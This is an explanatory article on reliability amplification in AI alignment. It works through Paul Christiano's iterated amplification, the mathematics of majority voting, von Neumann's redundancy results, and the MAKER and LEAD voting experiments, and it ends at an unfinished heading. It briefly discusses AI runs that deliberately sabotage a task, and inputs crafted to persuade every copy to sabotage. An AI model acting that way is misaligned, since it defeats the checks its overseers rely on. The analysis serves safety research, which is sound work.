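# Reliability amplification by voting: why repeated sampling removes rare failures but not likely ones

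## What is reliability amplification meant to do?

Reliability amplification is meant to turn an AI agent that usually behaves well into a group that misbehaves much less often. The usual method is to run the agent several times on the same input and combine the outputs by voting. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), posed the problem in October 2016 as part of a larger plan for training capable AI systems. The basic technique is older, since engineers have long had computers work out a result three times and keep the majority answer.

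Running an agent again is useful only if the second run can come out differently from the first. A language model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next step from the text with that token added, so one early difference can change the rest of the reply. A run, or sub-agent, is one complete execution of this process, and its output counts as one vote. Runs use the same model and input but different random draws.

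How much the replies vary depends heavily on the question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) collected at least 30 replies to most of its questions. When asked about being disconnected, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) put 175 short, clear questions to a range of models twenty times each. The standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position in all twenty replies on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model, though the wording varied.

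### How errors compound

Christiano needed reliability because of capability amplification, a separate operation that builds a stronger but slower agent out of many runs of a weaker one. In one of his examples, an agent cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Someone can still ask it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. This conclusion depends on all three answers. If the agent had mistakenly added a zero and answered 3,600 grams for salt, the person would have concluded that salt is more soluble.

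In Christiano's main illustration, a result depends on ten decisions, each bad 1% of the time, and the result is bad about 10% of the time. *Iterated Amplification*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, states the assumption that one bad decision makes the whole result bad, and gives the more exact figure of 9.6%. This is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, the chance that at least one of ten independent decisions is bad. If the decisions are not independent, the figure can be lower, because bad decisions that occur together spoil fewer results, but it cannot exceed 10%.

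One round of this might be tolerable, but Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, called for many. Its purpose was to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. In each round, many copies of a weak agent work together on a task, and a new, faster agent learns to do alone what the group did (a step known as distillation). Copies of the new agent then form the next group. With ten decisions per round, if each new agent reproduces its group's failure rate, an initial rate of 1% becomes 9.6% after one round, 63% after two and over 99.99% after three. A much lower initial rate only delays this. A rate of one in a million passes 9% after five rounds and 63% after six.

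A new agent that learns by imitating the group will also imitate its failures. If it learns from a score instead, Christiano argued, an overseer who errs 1% of the time shifts the score by only about 0.01, so the agent still has good reason to avoid a terrible action. Training on scores therefore already provides some reliability amplification, though the trained agent can still make mistakes of its own, and those compound like any others.

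Reliability amplification is meant to restore, in each round, the reliability that capability amplification loses. In the best case Christiano considered, it cuts a failure rate ε to roughly ε². If, ignoring constant factors, each round of reliability amplification squares the rate and capability amplification then multiplies it by ten, an agent that starts at 1% goes to 0.1% after one round and 0.001% after two. An agent that starts above 10% gets worse, so the method needs an agent that is already fairly reliable. Reliability amplification also reduces capability, because copies that spend time checking each other have less time for the task. Christiano hoped that the two kinds of amplification could alternate so that both capability and reliability rose on balance, which he thought quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

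### What "usually behaves well" means

Christiano's definition treats an agent as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every input. An agent that makes random draws also fits the definition, because each way of fixing all the draws in advance gives a particular policy. Running the agent therefore amounts to picking a policy from a distribution, which Christiano labelled A.

A policy is benign if it behaves well on all inputs. The distribution A is *ε-close to a benign policy* if it is within total variation distance ε of some distribution made up only of benign policies. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Christiano offers a simpler reading that is enough for most purposes, in which the run is aligned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε, meaning that it does whatever harm it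 can. Most real failures aren't adversarial, but assuming that they are is the safer choice, because a group that can withstand deliberate sabotage can also withstand mistakes by a member who is no more capable than the saboteur.

The task is to take an agent A that is ε-close to benign and use it to build a new agent, A⁺, that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. The builder may use any number of copies of A, and A⁺ may run for far longer than A (Christiano's figures are one second for A and a day for A⁺). The policy must be of similar capability because otherwise an agent that never did anything would count as a perfect solution.

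A benign policy must behave well on *all* inputs. The failure probability p(x) is the chance that a single run fails on input x. For any x, a benign policy fails with probability zero, while A fails with probability p(x). These probabilities may differ by at most ε, so p(x) is at most ε for every input. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly except on one input, where it always fails. Its p(x) there is 1, so by this definition its distance from any benign distribution is also 1, the maximum, even if nobody ever comes across that input.

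So the definition covers agents that fail by chance when their outputs are sampled, but not agents that fail because of the input someone gave them.

### Random and persistent failure

Christiano illustrated the difference with two scenarios in which copies of himself work together. In the first, each copy feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction on one day in a million. Two copies are very unlikely to feel this urge on the same day, so a large group will almost never contain more than one saboteur, and the others can outvote it. Christiano thought such a group might go wrong only one day in a billion.

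In the second picture, a clever argument convinces a copy that it should sabotage the work. Adding copies doesn't help, because ten copies shown the same argument will all sabotage it.

The urge is a random failure, meaning that it happens on few runs of a given input and would probably vanish if the input were run again. The argument causes a persistent failure, which happens on most runs of a given input, so rerunning the input usually repeats it. Both can be rare in ordinary use, the urge because it occurs on few runs and the argument because few inputs contain it.

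The figure people usually quote for an AI system, its average failure rate, does not distinguish between the two. It is p(x) averaged over the inputs the system receives. Each of the three systems below has an average failure rate of 1%.

| Failure probability p(x) | Average failure rate | Chance that a second run fails where the first one failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% on every input | 1% | 1% |
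| 20% on one input in twenty, zero elsewhere | 1% | 20% |
| 100% on one input in a hundred, zero elsewhere | 1% | 100% |

A tester who tries each input once will see about one failure in a hundred from each of the three. To tell them apart, the tester has to rerun the inputs that failed. The last column is the average of p(x)² divided by the average of p(x), and it is a much better guide than the average rate to whether repeated runs will help.

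Hägele and colleagues measured something very close to the last column of the table. They split a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance), so that error equals bias squared plus variance, and reported variance as a share of the total. With squared error on a task that a run either passes or fails, the error is p(x), the squared bias is p(x)², and the variance is the remaining p(x)(1 − p(x)). Over a set of inputs, the variance share is therefore the chance that a fresh run succeeds where an earlier one failed, which is one minus that column. They used this kind of squared error on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software and unit tests check the repairs, and related formulas on multiple-choice questions.

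Their main finding was that the variance share grows as models reason longer or take more actions. This is mildly encouraging for repairing failures on long tasks by rerunning them, and they report that new runs often did fix failures. However, on the multiple-choice tests they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so some of the variance there came from changes in the input. Even with a large variance share, a fresh run might pass only three times in ten, in which case the majority still fails.

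Researchers disagree about whether stronger models fail more randomly. In the Qwen3 family, Hägele and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though they called the second trend noisy. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite of the original study's headline trend. They also object to treating all variation as incoherence, since a perfectly coherent model may vary its answer when a question has two readings or when the model has no preference between the options. That objection seems right, and it matters for voting too, because a split vote on an ambiguous question doesn't necessarily mean that any run has failed.

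Neither study provides much evidence about the failures Christiano had in mind. Graham and colleagues' coherence measure records whether replies contradict each other, not whether they are right, so a model that is wrong in the same way twenty times gets a perfect score. Twenty runs are also too few to reliably catch a rare lapse. A failure with p(x) of 1% would be absent from about 82% of such batches, and an urge that comes one day in a million would almost never appear.

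Christiano treated the second picture as a separate research problem, security amplification, which means building a group for which a harmful input is much harder to find than it is for one agent. He preferred to measure security by how hard the search is rather than by the share of inputs that are harmful. This is sensible because someone looking for a harmful input does not pick inputs at random. If a harmful input is hard enough to find, nobody will find one in practice. He expected the solution to look very different from a vote, and proposed dividing the input so that no single agent reads all of it.

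Later accounts do not always distinguish the two problems. *Iterated Amplification* introduces reliability amplification as a remedy for an AI that occasionally goes wrong, "especially when faced with rare or unusual inputs". In its example, three instances of one language model read the same patient's symptoms and vote on a diagnosis. If one instance makes a mistake on an ordinary case, the other two will outvote it. But if the case is unusual and the model misreads it most of the time, two or three of the instances will probably agree on the wrong disease, and the textbook's rule would count that diagnosis as "more reliable" because they agree.

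## How far can voting push down a rare failure?

Voting can make a random failure almost as rare as desired, given enough runs. Five runs are enough to cut a failure rate from 1% to about 0.001%. This works only if the runs fail independently and a single run fails less than half the time on the input at hand.

### The majority formula

Take one input on which each run fails with probability p, and run the agent three times. The majority fails if at least two of the runs do. Two particular runs fail while the third succeeds with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three ways to pick the pair. All three fail with probability p³. The total is

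3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at 1%, this comes to 0.0298%, or about one failure in 3,400.

The same counting works for any odd number of votes. With 2n + 1 votes, the majority fails if n + 1 or more runs fail. Write C(2n+1, j) for the number of ways to choose j runs out of 2n + 1. The probability that the majority fails is then the sum of

C(2n+1, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)²ⁿ⁺¹⁻ʲ

over every j from n + 1 to 2n + 1. Each term has one more factor of p than the term before it, so when p is small the first term makes up nearly the whole sum, and it is roughly C(2n+1, n+1) · pⁿ⁺¹. For five votes this is 10p³, and for seven it is 35p⁴.

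| One run fails | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 5 fails | Majority of 7 fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.00099% | 0.000034% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |

When p is small, adding two votes multiplies the failure rate by between 3p and 4p. This reduces failures about thirtyfold when p is 1% but only about threefold when p is 10%, so less reliable agents benefit less from voting.

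Three votes square the failure rate, as Christiano hoped, but also multiply the result by three. He left out this constant factor, which matters for weaker agents. If capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, three votes per decision offset the increase only when the agent's initial failure rate is below about 3.4%. Five votes raise that limit to about 11%.

The formula counts a group as failed whenever most of its runs fail, even if they fail in different ways. This is pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because if two of five runs return the right answer and the other three return different wrong ones, the right answer still wins a plurality vote. But Christiano treated failed runs as adversaries, which would presumably all vote for the same answer, so the pessimistic count is right for his purposes.

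### Why extra reliability is cheap

A simpler bound shows how the number of votes and the failure rate are related. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives it from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved. Suppose the agent runs N times. On average, a share p of the runs fails. For the majority to fail, the actual share has to reach one half, which means overshooting its average by at least 1/2 − p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an overshoot of size t to exp(−2Nt²), so

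chance that the majority fails ≤ exp(−2N(1/2 − p)²)

The number of votes is in the exponent, so each added vote shrinks the bound by the same factor. Reaching a failure rate of δ takes at most ln(1/δ) / (2(1/2 − p)²) votes, up to rounding. Reducing the failure rate by a factor of a thousand therefore adds the same number of votes, whatever the rate was before.

The bound is loose when p is small. At p = 1% it gives 29 votes for one failure in a million, but the exact formula shows that seven are enough, and that fifteen are enough for one in a trillion. Because the bound depends on (1/2 − p)², the number of votes it gives rises steeply as p approaches 1/2. At p = 40%, it gives 691 votes for one failure in a million.

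In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) treat this exponential fall as the easy case, in which all the agents look for one hidden answer and err independently. How the agents are connected hardly matters in that case. Their theory covers tasks made of many linked claims, but it too leaves out failures that agents share and wrong answers that an agent gives confidently.

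### What "independent" has to mean

Two runs of a model on the same input use separate random draws, so it seems natural to call them independent. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, is more careful. The runs are independent once the input is fixed. Over a whole set of inputs they are correlated, because they meet the same easy and hard cases. (Even with a fixed input, independence can break down if one run sees another's answer or if the server reuses hidden state between them.)

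So the majority formula applies to one input at a time, and the average comes afterwards. Anyone who puts an average failure rate straight into the formula will usually get a figure that is too good. Three votes have very different effects on the three systems compared earlier, which all fail 1% of the time on average:

- With p = 1% on every input, the rate falls to 0.03%.
- With p = 20% on one input in twenty and zero elsewhere, it falls only to 0.52%.
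- With certain failure on one input in a hundred, it stays at 1%.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a voting system for businesses, assumes that runs with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) err independently, so two runs err together with probability p². This is reasonable when p is the error rate for one action on one input, as the paper defines it. It would be wrong for an error rate measured across many inputs, which is the figure a developer usually has.

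For yes-or-no decisions, Liu offers a way to tell the difference by running the model just twice on each of a set of questions with known answers. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, a majority of three is certain to beat a single run on average, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. The condition applies to the true frequencies, so a small sample needs a margin for error. The second system in the list passes easily, with 1.6% split pairs and 0.2% doubly wrong pairs. The third fails because it never produces a split pair. Liu tried the method on two standard sets of language questions, QNLI and QQP, and found a case where a model with lower single-run accuracy than another became the more accurate of the two after voting.

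Voting helps a system that passes this test, but the benefit may have a limit. Suppose p is 1% on almost every input, but one input in 100,000 makes every run fail. Five votes reduce the random failures to about 0.001%. The inputs that always fail contribute another 0.001%, and more votes can't bring the total below that. Aksu proves more generally that a shared cause of error sets a floor above zero on the failure rate whenever it can make the voters worse than chance. A system whose single runs are already good probably reaches this floor after very few votes.

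### Unreliable parts and unreliable voters

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) used the expression 3p² − 2p³ to work out how a machine could be more reliable than its parts, which at the time were vacuum tubes and relays. He presented the work in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures at the California Institute of Technology published in 1956. In a chain of unreliable parts, errors accumulate until the original information is lost. Von Neumann's example was a one-bit memory that flips by mistake with a small probability in each cycle. After enough cycles, its content is no better than a coin toss.

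His remedy was to feed the same information into three identical machines and accept the result that most of them gave. A component that he called a majority organ took the vote. It was made of the same stuff as everything else, so it could fail too. Let v be the probability that the voter malfunctions and puts out the opposite of what it should. The output is wrong if the voter works and most of its inputs are wrong, or if the voter malfunctions and most of its inputs are right. Together these give

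v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³)

If each machine fails 1% of the time and the voter 0.1% of the time, the result fails about 0.13% of the time, and the voter causes most of those failures. Adding more machines in front of the same voter can't bring the rate below the voter's own failure rate, v, because, as von Neumann put it, the whole system cannot be more reliable than its last component.

Von Neumann then asked what happens when a machine votes repeatedly throughout a long computation. If the voter fails more than one time in six, repeated voting raises the error rate until the output is random. Below one in six, the error rate settles slightly above the voter's own failure rate, so with voters that fail 8% of the time it stays at roughly 10%. For networks of arbitrary design, his proof required parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and the number of parts roughly tripled with each further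 step in the computation. A computation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, and he called the procedure impractical.

His better design removed the single final voter and carried each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one. The signal meant yes if at least 93% of the lines were active and no if at most 7% were, and anything in between counted as a malfunction. At every stage, further components took majorities over random groups of lines to correct errors in the bundle. The groups had to be random because lines that had just come out of the same component would all be right or all be wrong, so a vote among them would correct nothing.

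With parts that failed 0.5% of the time, he estimated that a bundle of 1,000 lines would malfunction in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in less than one in a billion. A computer with 2,500 tubes needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would have made it 1,600 times more reliable. The bundle size grew only with the logarithm of the reliability required, but the bundles had to be absurdly large to begin with.

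Von Neumann's calculations assumed that each part fails with a constant probability, whatever its inputs and whatever happened before. He called this assumption unrealistic but did not try to do without it. In the terms used for AI agents, he assumed that p(x) is the same for every x.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed voting among three copies for military and space computers that nobody could repair during a mission. They found that reliability depends heavily on where the voting takes place. A computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure has a 37% chance of finishing. Three whole computers with one vote at the end do worse, at about 31%, because each is more likely to fail than not. But dividing the same computer into 60 modules, triplicating each module and voting after each one raises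 the chance to 95%.

That figure assumes perfect voters. Lyons and Vanderkulk also gave each of the three copies of a module its own voting circuit, so that a broken voter would spoil only one copy and the other two could outvote it. With 99.9% reliable voting circuits, 67 modules were enough for 95% reliability. The best possible result was 98.8%, with about 1,000 modules and six times the original equipment. Dividing the computer further would have lowered its reliability, because the extra voters would have caused more failures than they prevented.

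The voter is a smaller worry for language models. It is usually a few lines of ordinary code, and it practically never fails if it can compare outputs character by character. If another model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, however, v is no longer negligible. Independence is the bigger worry, because every run of a language model uses the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and gets the same input. Copies of a circuit are separate physical objects, so one can burn out while the others keep working.

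### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

Taking a fixed number of votes uses as many runs on easy inputs as on hard ones. Instead, one can keep running the agent until one answer has k more votes than any other. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, based on a classic statistical procedure for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible.

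Its error rate has a neat derivation. Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong answer, and each run gives the wrong one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number r of wrong votes and r + k right ones. Now flip every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the original was ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. Every sequence that ends well has such a partner, so the odds in favour of the right answer are ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ to 1. The rule therefore picks the wrong answer with probability

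1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues use p for the chance that a vote is *correct*, so the same expression gives them the probability that the rule's answer is right.

With p = 1% and k = 3, the rule errs about once in 970,000 decisions. It needs 3.06 runs on average, because 97% of the time the first three runs all give the right answer and it can stop. A fixed vote among three runs uses almost as many runs but errs once in 3,400 decisions. The rule does better because it adds runs only when the first three disagree.

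Real agents can be wrong in more than one way. Meyerson and colleagues could not find an exact formula for this, so they assumed the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer.

For a task with s steps, each of which has to be right, the chance of finishing without an error is (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)⁻ˢ. For a fixed chance of success, the required lead k grows only with the logarithm of s. A 95% chance of completing a million steps requires a lead of three if single runs fail 0.1% of the time, four if they fail 1% of the time, and eight if they fail 10% of the time. The total number of runs grows as s · ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

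This holds if each run handles a single step. If a run has to produce a block of m steps before the vote, two runs agree only when they match on the whole block, and the expected amount of computation grows exponentially with m. Lyons and Vanderkulk voted after each module instead of once at the end for the same reason.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, built a system called MAKER to test this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Earlier work had found that the leading models of 2025 could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks, but almost never for many more.

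MAKER called a model once for every move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which both went into the next prompt. The researchers first measured how often different models got a single step wrong. Small, cheap models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because they expected it to have the lowest total cost among the commercial models. By their formula, it needed a lead of three votes.

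They also checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice over 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times, which is what independence predicts. At one error in a thousand, a sample of this size would contain a double error only about one time in a hundred. But the check would probably have missed a very rare problem. If one step in 100,000 always went wrong, the sample would most likely contain no such steps, while the full task would contain about ten, and any one of them would have ruined it.

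The full run made no errors, whereas a model that errs once in a thousand steps would have made about a thousand without voting. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts, and those three rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to reach three votes, would also have made no errors.

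Voting corrected nearly all of the mistakes even though the sampling had very little randomness and the runs differed only slightly. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the most likely one. MAKER drew the first vote on each step at temperature 0 and all the others at 0.1.

### Signs of shared errors

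MAKER discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and ran the step again, which the researchers call red-flagging. They reasoned that a long or garbled reply to such a simple question is a sign of confusion. In one reply, the model treated a disk as free to move although another disk lay on top of it. It found three legal moves when, according to its instructions, there should have been exactly one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

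Such replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The benefit appeared on steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had been equally hard, the whole task should have had one or two such steps. When the researchers counted overlong replies and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them, they found far more. Discarding these replies removed some of the excess. So some steps were harder than others, which the check on 10,000 steps had not shown.

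Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other step. One peg held only disk 13, and another held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong replies printed in the paper, the model treated the bottom of the stack as the top and moved disk 13 onto disk 14.

The right answer won by three votes, so it had at most ten of the 18. At least eight votes were wrong, on a task where normally about one in a thousand is. MAKER's way of counting also helped the right answer win. Each vote consisted of the move and the resulting position together. The wrong replies agreed on the move but wrote down the position in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as two answers and split their votes. If a run fails eight times in 18 and all the failures agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the wrong answer about a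 third of the time. The researchers drew more samples afterwards and the right answer pulled further ahead, so it was probably the most likely answer all along, though by a much smaller margin than the formula assumes.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few steps had much higher error rates "for no apparent reason", and that one such step can be enough to make a long task fail. They suggest rewording the prompt from run to run as one way to make the runs less likely to share the same errors.

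### What MAKER did not test

The researchers supplied the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. Supplying this strategy helped less than it might seem, since models asked to come up with one most often suggested it, but it did reduce each step to applying a short rule. In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini agents multiplied large numbers by breaking up the task themselves, voting on how to divide it as well as on the answers. As the researchers raised the number of votes required, the success rate reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. That is encouraging, but multiplication has a known method and a single right answer.

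Every step of the puzzle also had only one right answer, in a fixed format, so the program could count votes by looking for exact matches. Because the researchers knew all the right answers beforehand, they could measure the error rate and choose k before they started, which few real tasks allow.

Nobody was trying to make MAKER fail, either. The inputs came from the puzzle itself, and step 10,241 turned up by accident in about a million tries. An attacker would have searched for steps like it, or for a position that fooled the model every time.

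### The same method on a different puzzle

Results from *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggest that the Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting. Models had to write out the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle in a single reply, with the disks relabelled at random so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with length as expected if small random errors were accumulating. This average curve can't rule out a few hard steps, but it is consistent with MAKER's success.

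Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the core of MAKER's method on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It has a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on one side, n blue ones on the other and an empty cell between them. The two colours have to change places by sliding and jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. That is a few hundred moves at most in these experiments, compared with MAKER's million. As in MAKER, the model received a strategy and made one move per call, and an answer needed a lead of three votes. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting, over 50 attempts at each size:

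| n | Moves | Solved with one run per move | Solved with a lead of three votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% |

As the puzzle gets longer, the success rate jumps between nearly always and never, whereas it would fall steadily if errors were equally likely at every step. Pushkin and Abbé found the reason by sampling each step many times. GPT-5.2 was almost always right on most steps, but at n = 15 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them, and voting favours the wrong answer when the error rate is above one half. OpenAI's o4-mini had the same problem from n = 12 onwards. With voting, it solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

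This is a serious criticism of the idea that splitting a task into tiny steps and voting on each one will work in general. But Pushkin and Abbé left out the red-flagging, so it isn't a complete test of MAKER. They doubt that red-flagging would have helped much, since a model can be wrong in a short, well-formatted reply. That seems plausible given the errors they found. The models mostly lost count in long rows of identical checkers, with o4-mini leaving out a red one and GPT-5.2 adding a blue one. Counting the checkers would catch this mistake, and MAKER's parser did something similar by rejecting any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

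Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, accepts a move if a first batch of runs agrees on it. If the runs disagree, LEAD has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then pools the predictions for the current move, so some of the votes on a hard step come from a different input. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle from n = 13 to n = 16 and 80% of those at n = 17. LEAD used about five times as many tokens as plain voting on the smaller puzzles and 21 times as many at n = 17, where the first batch too often agreed on a wrong move and had to be much larger to reveal any disagreement.

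They also suspect much of the difficulty comes from the notation. In the Towers of Hanoi every disk has its own number, while the checkers are written as long strings of Rs and Bs. Numbering the checkers might remove many of the errors, but they did not try this.

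## Why does voting fail when a failure is likely?

Voting makes a group more likely to do whatever most of its runs do. Extra votes therefore make the group fail less often on an input if a single run fails less than half the time, and more often if a single run fails more than half the time. This is why GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping almost every time at some lengths and never at others.

The formula 3p² − 2p³ holds for any p. With p = 60%, a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

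The formula treats success and failure alike, so runs that fail 60% of the time produce a wrong majority exactly as often as runs that fail 40% of the time produce a right one. When runs fail more often than they succeed, adding votes therefore makes a right majority less likely. Taking 691 votes reduces a 40% failure rate to one in a million. If runs instead succeed 40% of the time, the same number of votes reduces the success rate to at most one in a million.

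With only three votes, the effect is modest in either direction. The failure rate on an input changes by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it. The change is never more than 9.6 percentage points. Three votes help most when p is about 21% and do the most harm when p is about 79%.

Waiting until one answer leads by three votes doesn't avoid the problem. If each run of a step has a 60% chance of error and all the wrong answers agree, this rule picks the wrong answer about 77% of the time (0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³)). Requiring a lead of five raises that to 88%. If every step of a task has to be right, the chance of completing it is at most 23% with one such step and about 1% with three. The rule needs about eight runs to decide such a step, versus about three for an easy one, so a slow decision is at least a warning sign.

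### Three systems with the same failure rate

Consider two of the systems compared earlier, here called A and B, and a new one, system C. Each fails on 1% of its runs:

- System A fails 1% of the time on every input.
- System B always fails on one input in 100 and never fails on the others.
- System C fails 60% of the time on one input in 60 and never fails on the others.

Voting removes nearly all of system A's failures, makes no difference to system B, and makes system C worse.

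| System | One run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 101 votes | Unlimited votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | practically 0 | 0 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 1.08% | 1.14% | 1.63% | 1.67% |

The last column follows from a limit that Liu derives. As the number of votes on an input grows, the share of failed runs approaches p(x), so the majority almost certainly fails if p(x) is above one half and almost certainly succeeds if it is below. The group's failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs with p(x) above one half, plus half the share of inputs with p(x) exactly one half, where the vote is equally likely to fail or succeed.

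In the limit of infinitely many votes, an input that fails 51% of the time contributes as much to the overall failure rate as one that always fails, while one that fails 49% of the time contributes nothing. But it takes roughly 13,500 votes to bring the second input's failure rate down to 1%.

A system that has both kinds of input can improve at first and then get worse as votes are added. Suppose a fifth of the inputs fail 10% of the time, a tenth fail 55% of the time, and the rest never fail. One run fails 7.5% of the time on average. Three votes reduce this to 6.3% and five to 6.1%, because failures in the 10% group drop quickly. After that, few failures remain in that group, while the 55% group keeps getting worse. The failure rate is 8.4% with 101 votes, higher than for a single run, and 10% with unlimited votes. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Are More LLM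 Calls All You Need?* that accuracy can rise and then fall as a system makes more calls to a model, which they also attributed to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

### Running each test input twice

A developer who knows the right answers can tell systems A, B and C apart by running every test input twice. Liu's analysis of such pairs of runs applies to decisions with two possible answers. It also applies to other tasks if the vote counts as right only when more than half of the runs are right.

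Let m be the average failure rate and d the share of inputs on which both runs fail. The correlation between the two runs is

(d − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Liu writes the formula with success rates, which gives the same number. Since d is the average of p(x)², the numerator is the variance of p(x) across inputs. The correlation is 0 if every input is equally likely to fail and 1 if every input either always fails or never does.

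| System | Both runs wrong | Exactly one run right | Correlation | Chance that a second run fails where the first one failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.01% | 1.98% | 0 | 1% |
| B | 1% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| C | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.60 | 60% |

Liu's condition for a guaranteed gain from three votes is that split pairs are more than twice as common as doubly wrong pairs. System A easily meets this condition, but Systems B and C do not.

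The condition comes from asking how bad things could be, given what two runs reveal. Three votes reduce the average failure rate by m − 3d + 2t, where t is the average of p(x)³. Two runs per input give m and d but not t, which would take a third run. However, t can't be arbitrarily small. The quantity p(p − d/m)² is never negative, and averaging it over the inputs gives t ≥ d²/m. Now write r for d/m, which is the chance that a second run fails where the first one failed. The reduction is then at least

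m(1 − r)(1 − 2r)

This is positive whenever r is between zero and one half. So three votes are certain to help on average if fewer than half of the reruns of failed inputs also fail. This condition on pairs uses the same one-half threshold as before.

System C is the worst case for its value of r. Putting 60% into the expression gives a change of −0.08 percentage points, which is exactly how much system C loses. But another system could produce almost exactly the same share of each kind of pair and still benefit from voting. For example, if 0.6% of inputs always fail and all the others fail 0.4% of the time, three votes cut the failure rate from 1% to about 0.6%. A system that fails Liu's test therefore isn't guaranteed to gain from voting, but it still may.

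Passing the test doesn't justify using more than three votes, either. The mixed system described above passes, since only 43% of reruns fail, but 101 votes make it worse than a single run. Liu also works out what two runs imply about the failure rate with unlimited votes, but the possible range can be wide. For a system with the same pairs as system C, it runs from 0.2% to 1.8%.

In practice the uncertainty may be smaller, because p(x) probably varies more smoothly across inputs than in these worst cases. Liu fitted a standard model of question difficulty to the pairs from 18 combinations of task, language model and temperature. Its forecasts of accuracy with three and five votes were off by about 0.2 percentage points on average, though they tended to be too optimistic. This is good enough for choosing how many votes to use on ordinary work, but it wouldn't help with a very rare persistent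 failure. Liu used 8,192 inputs for each task. If one input in 100,000 always fails, a test set of that size has a 92% chance of containing no such input.

### How much error is persistent in practice

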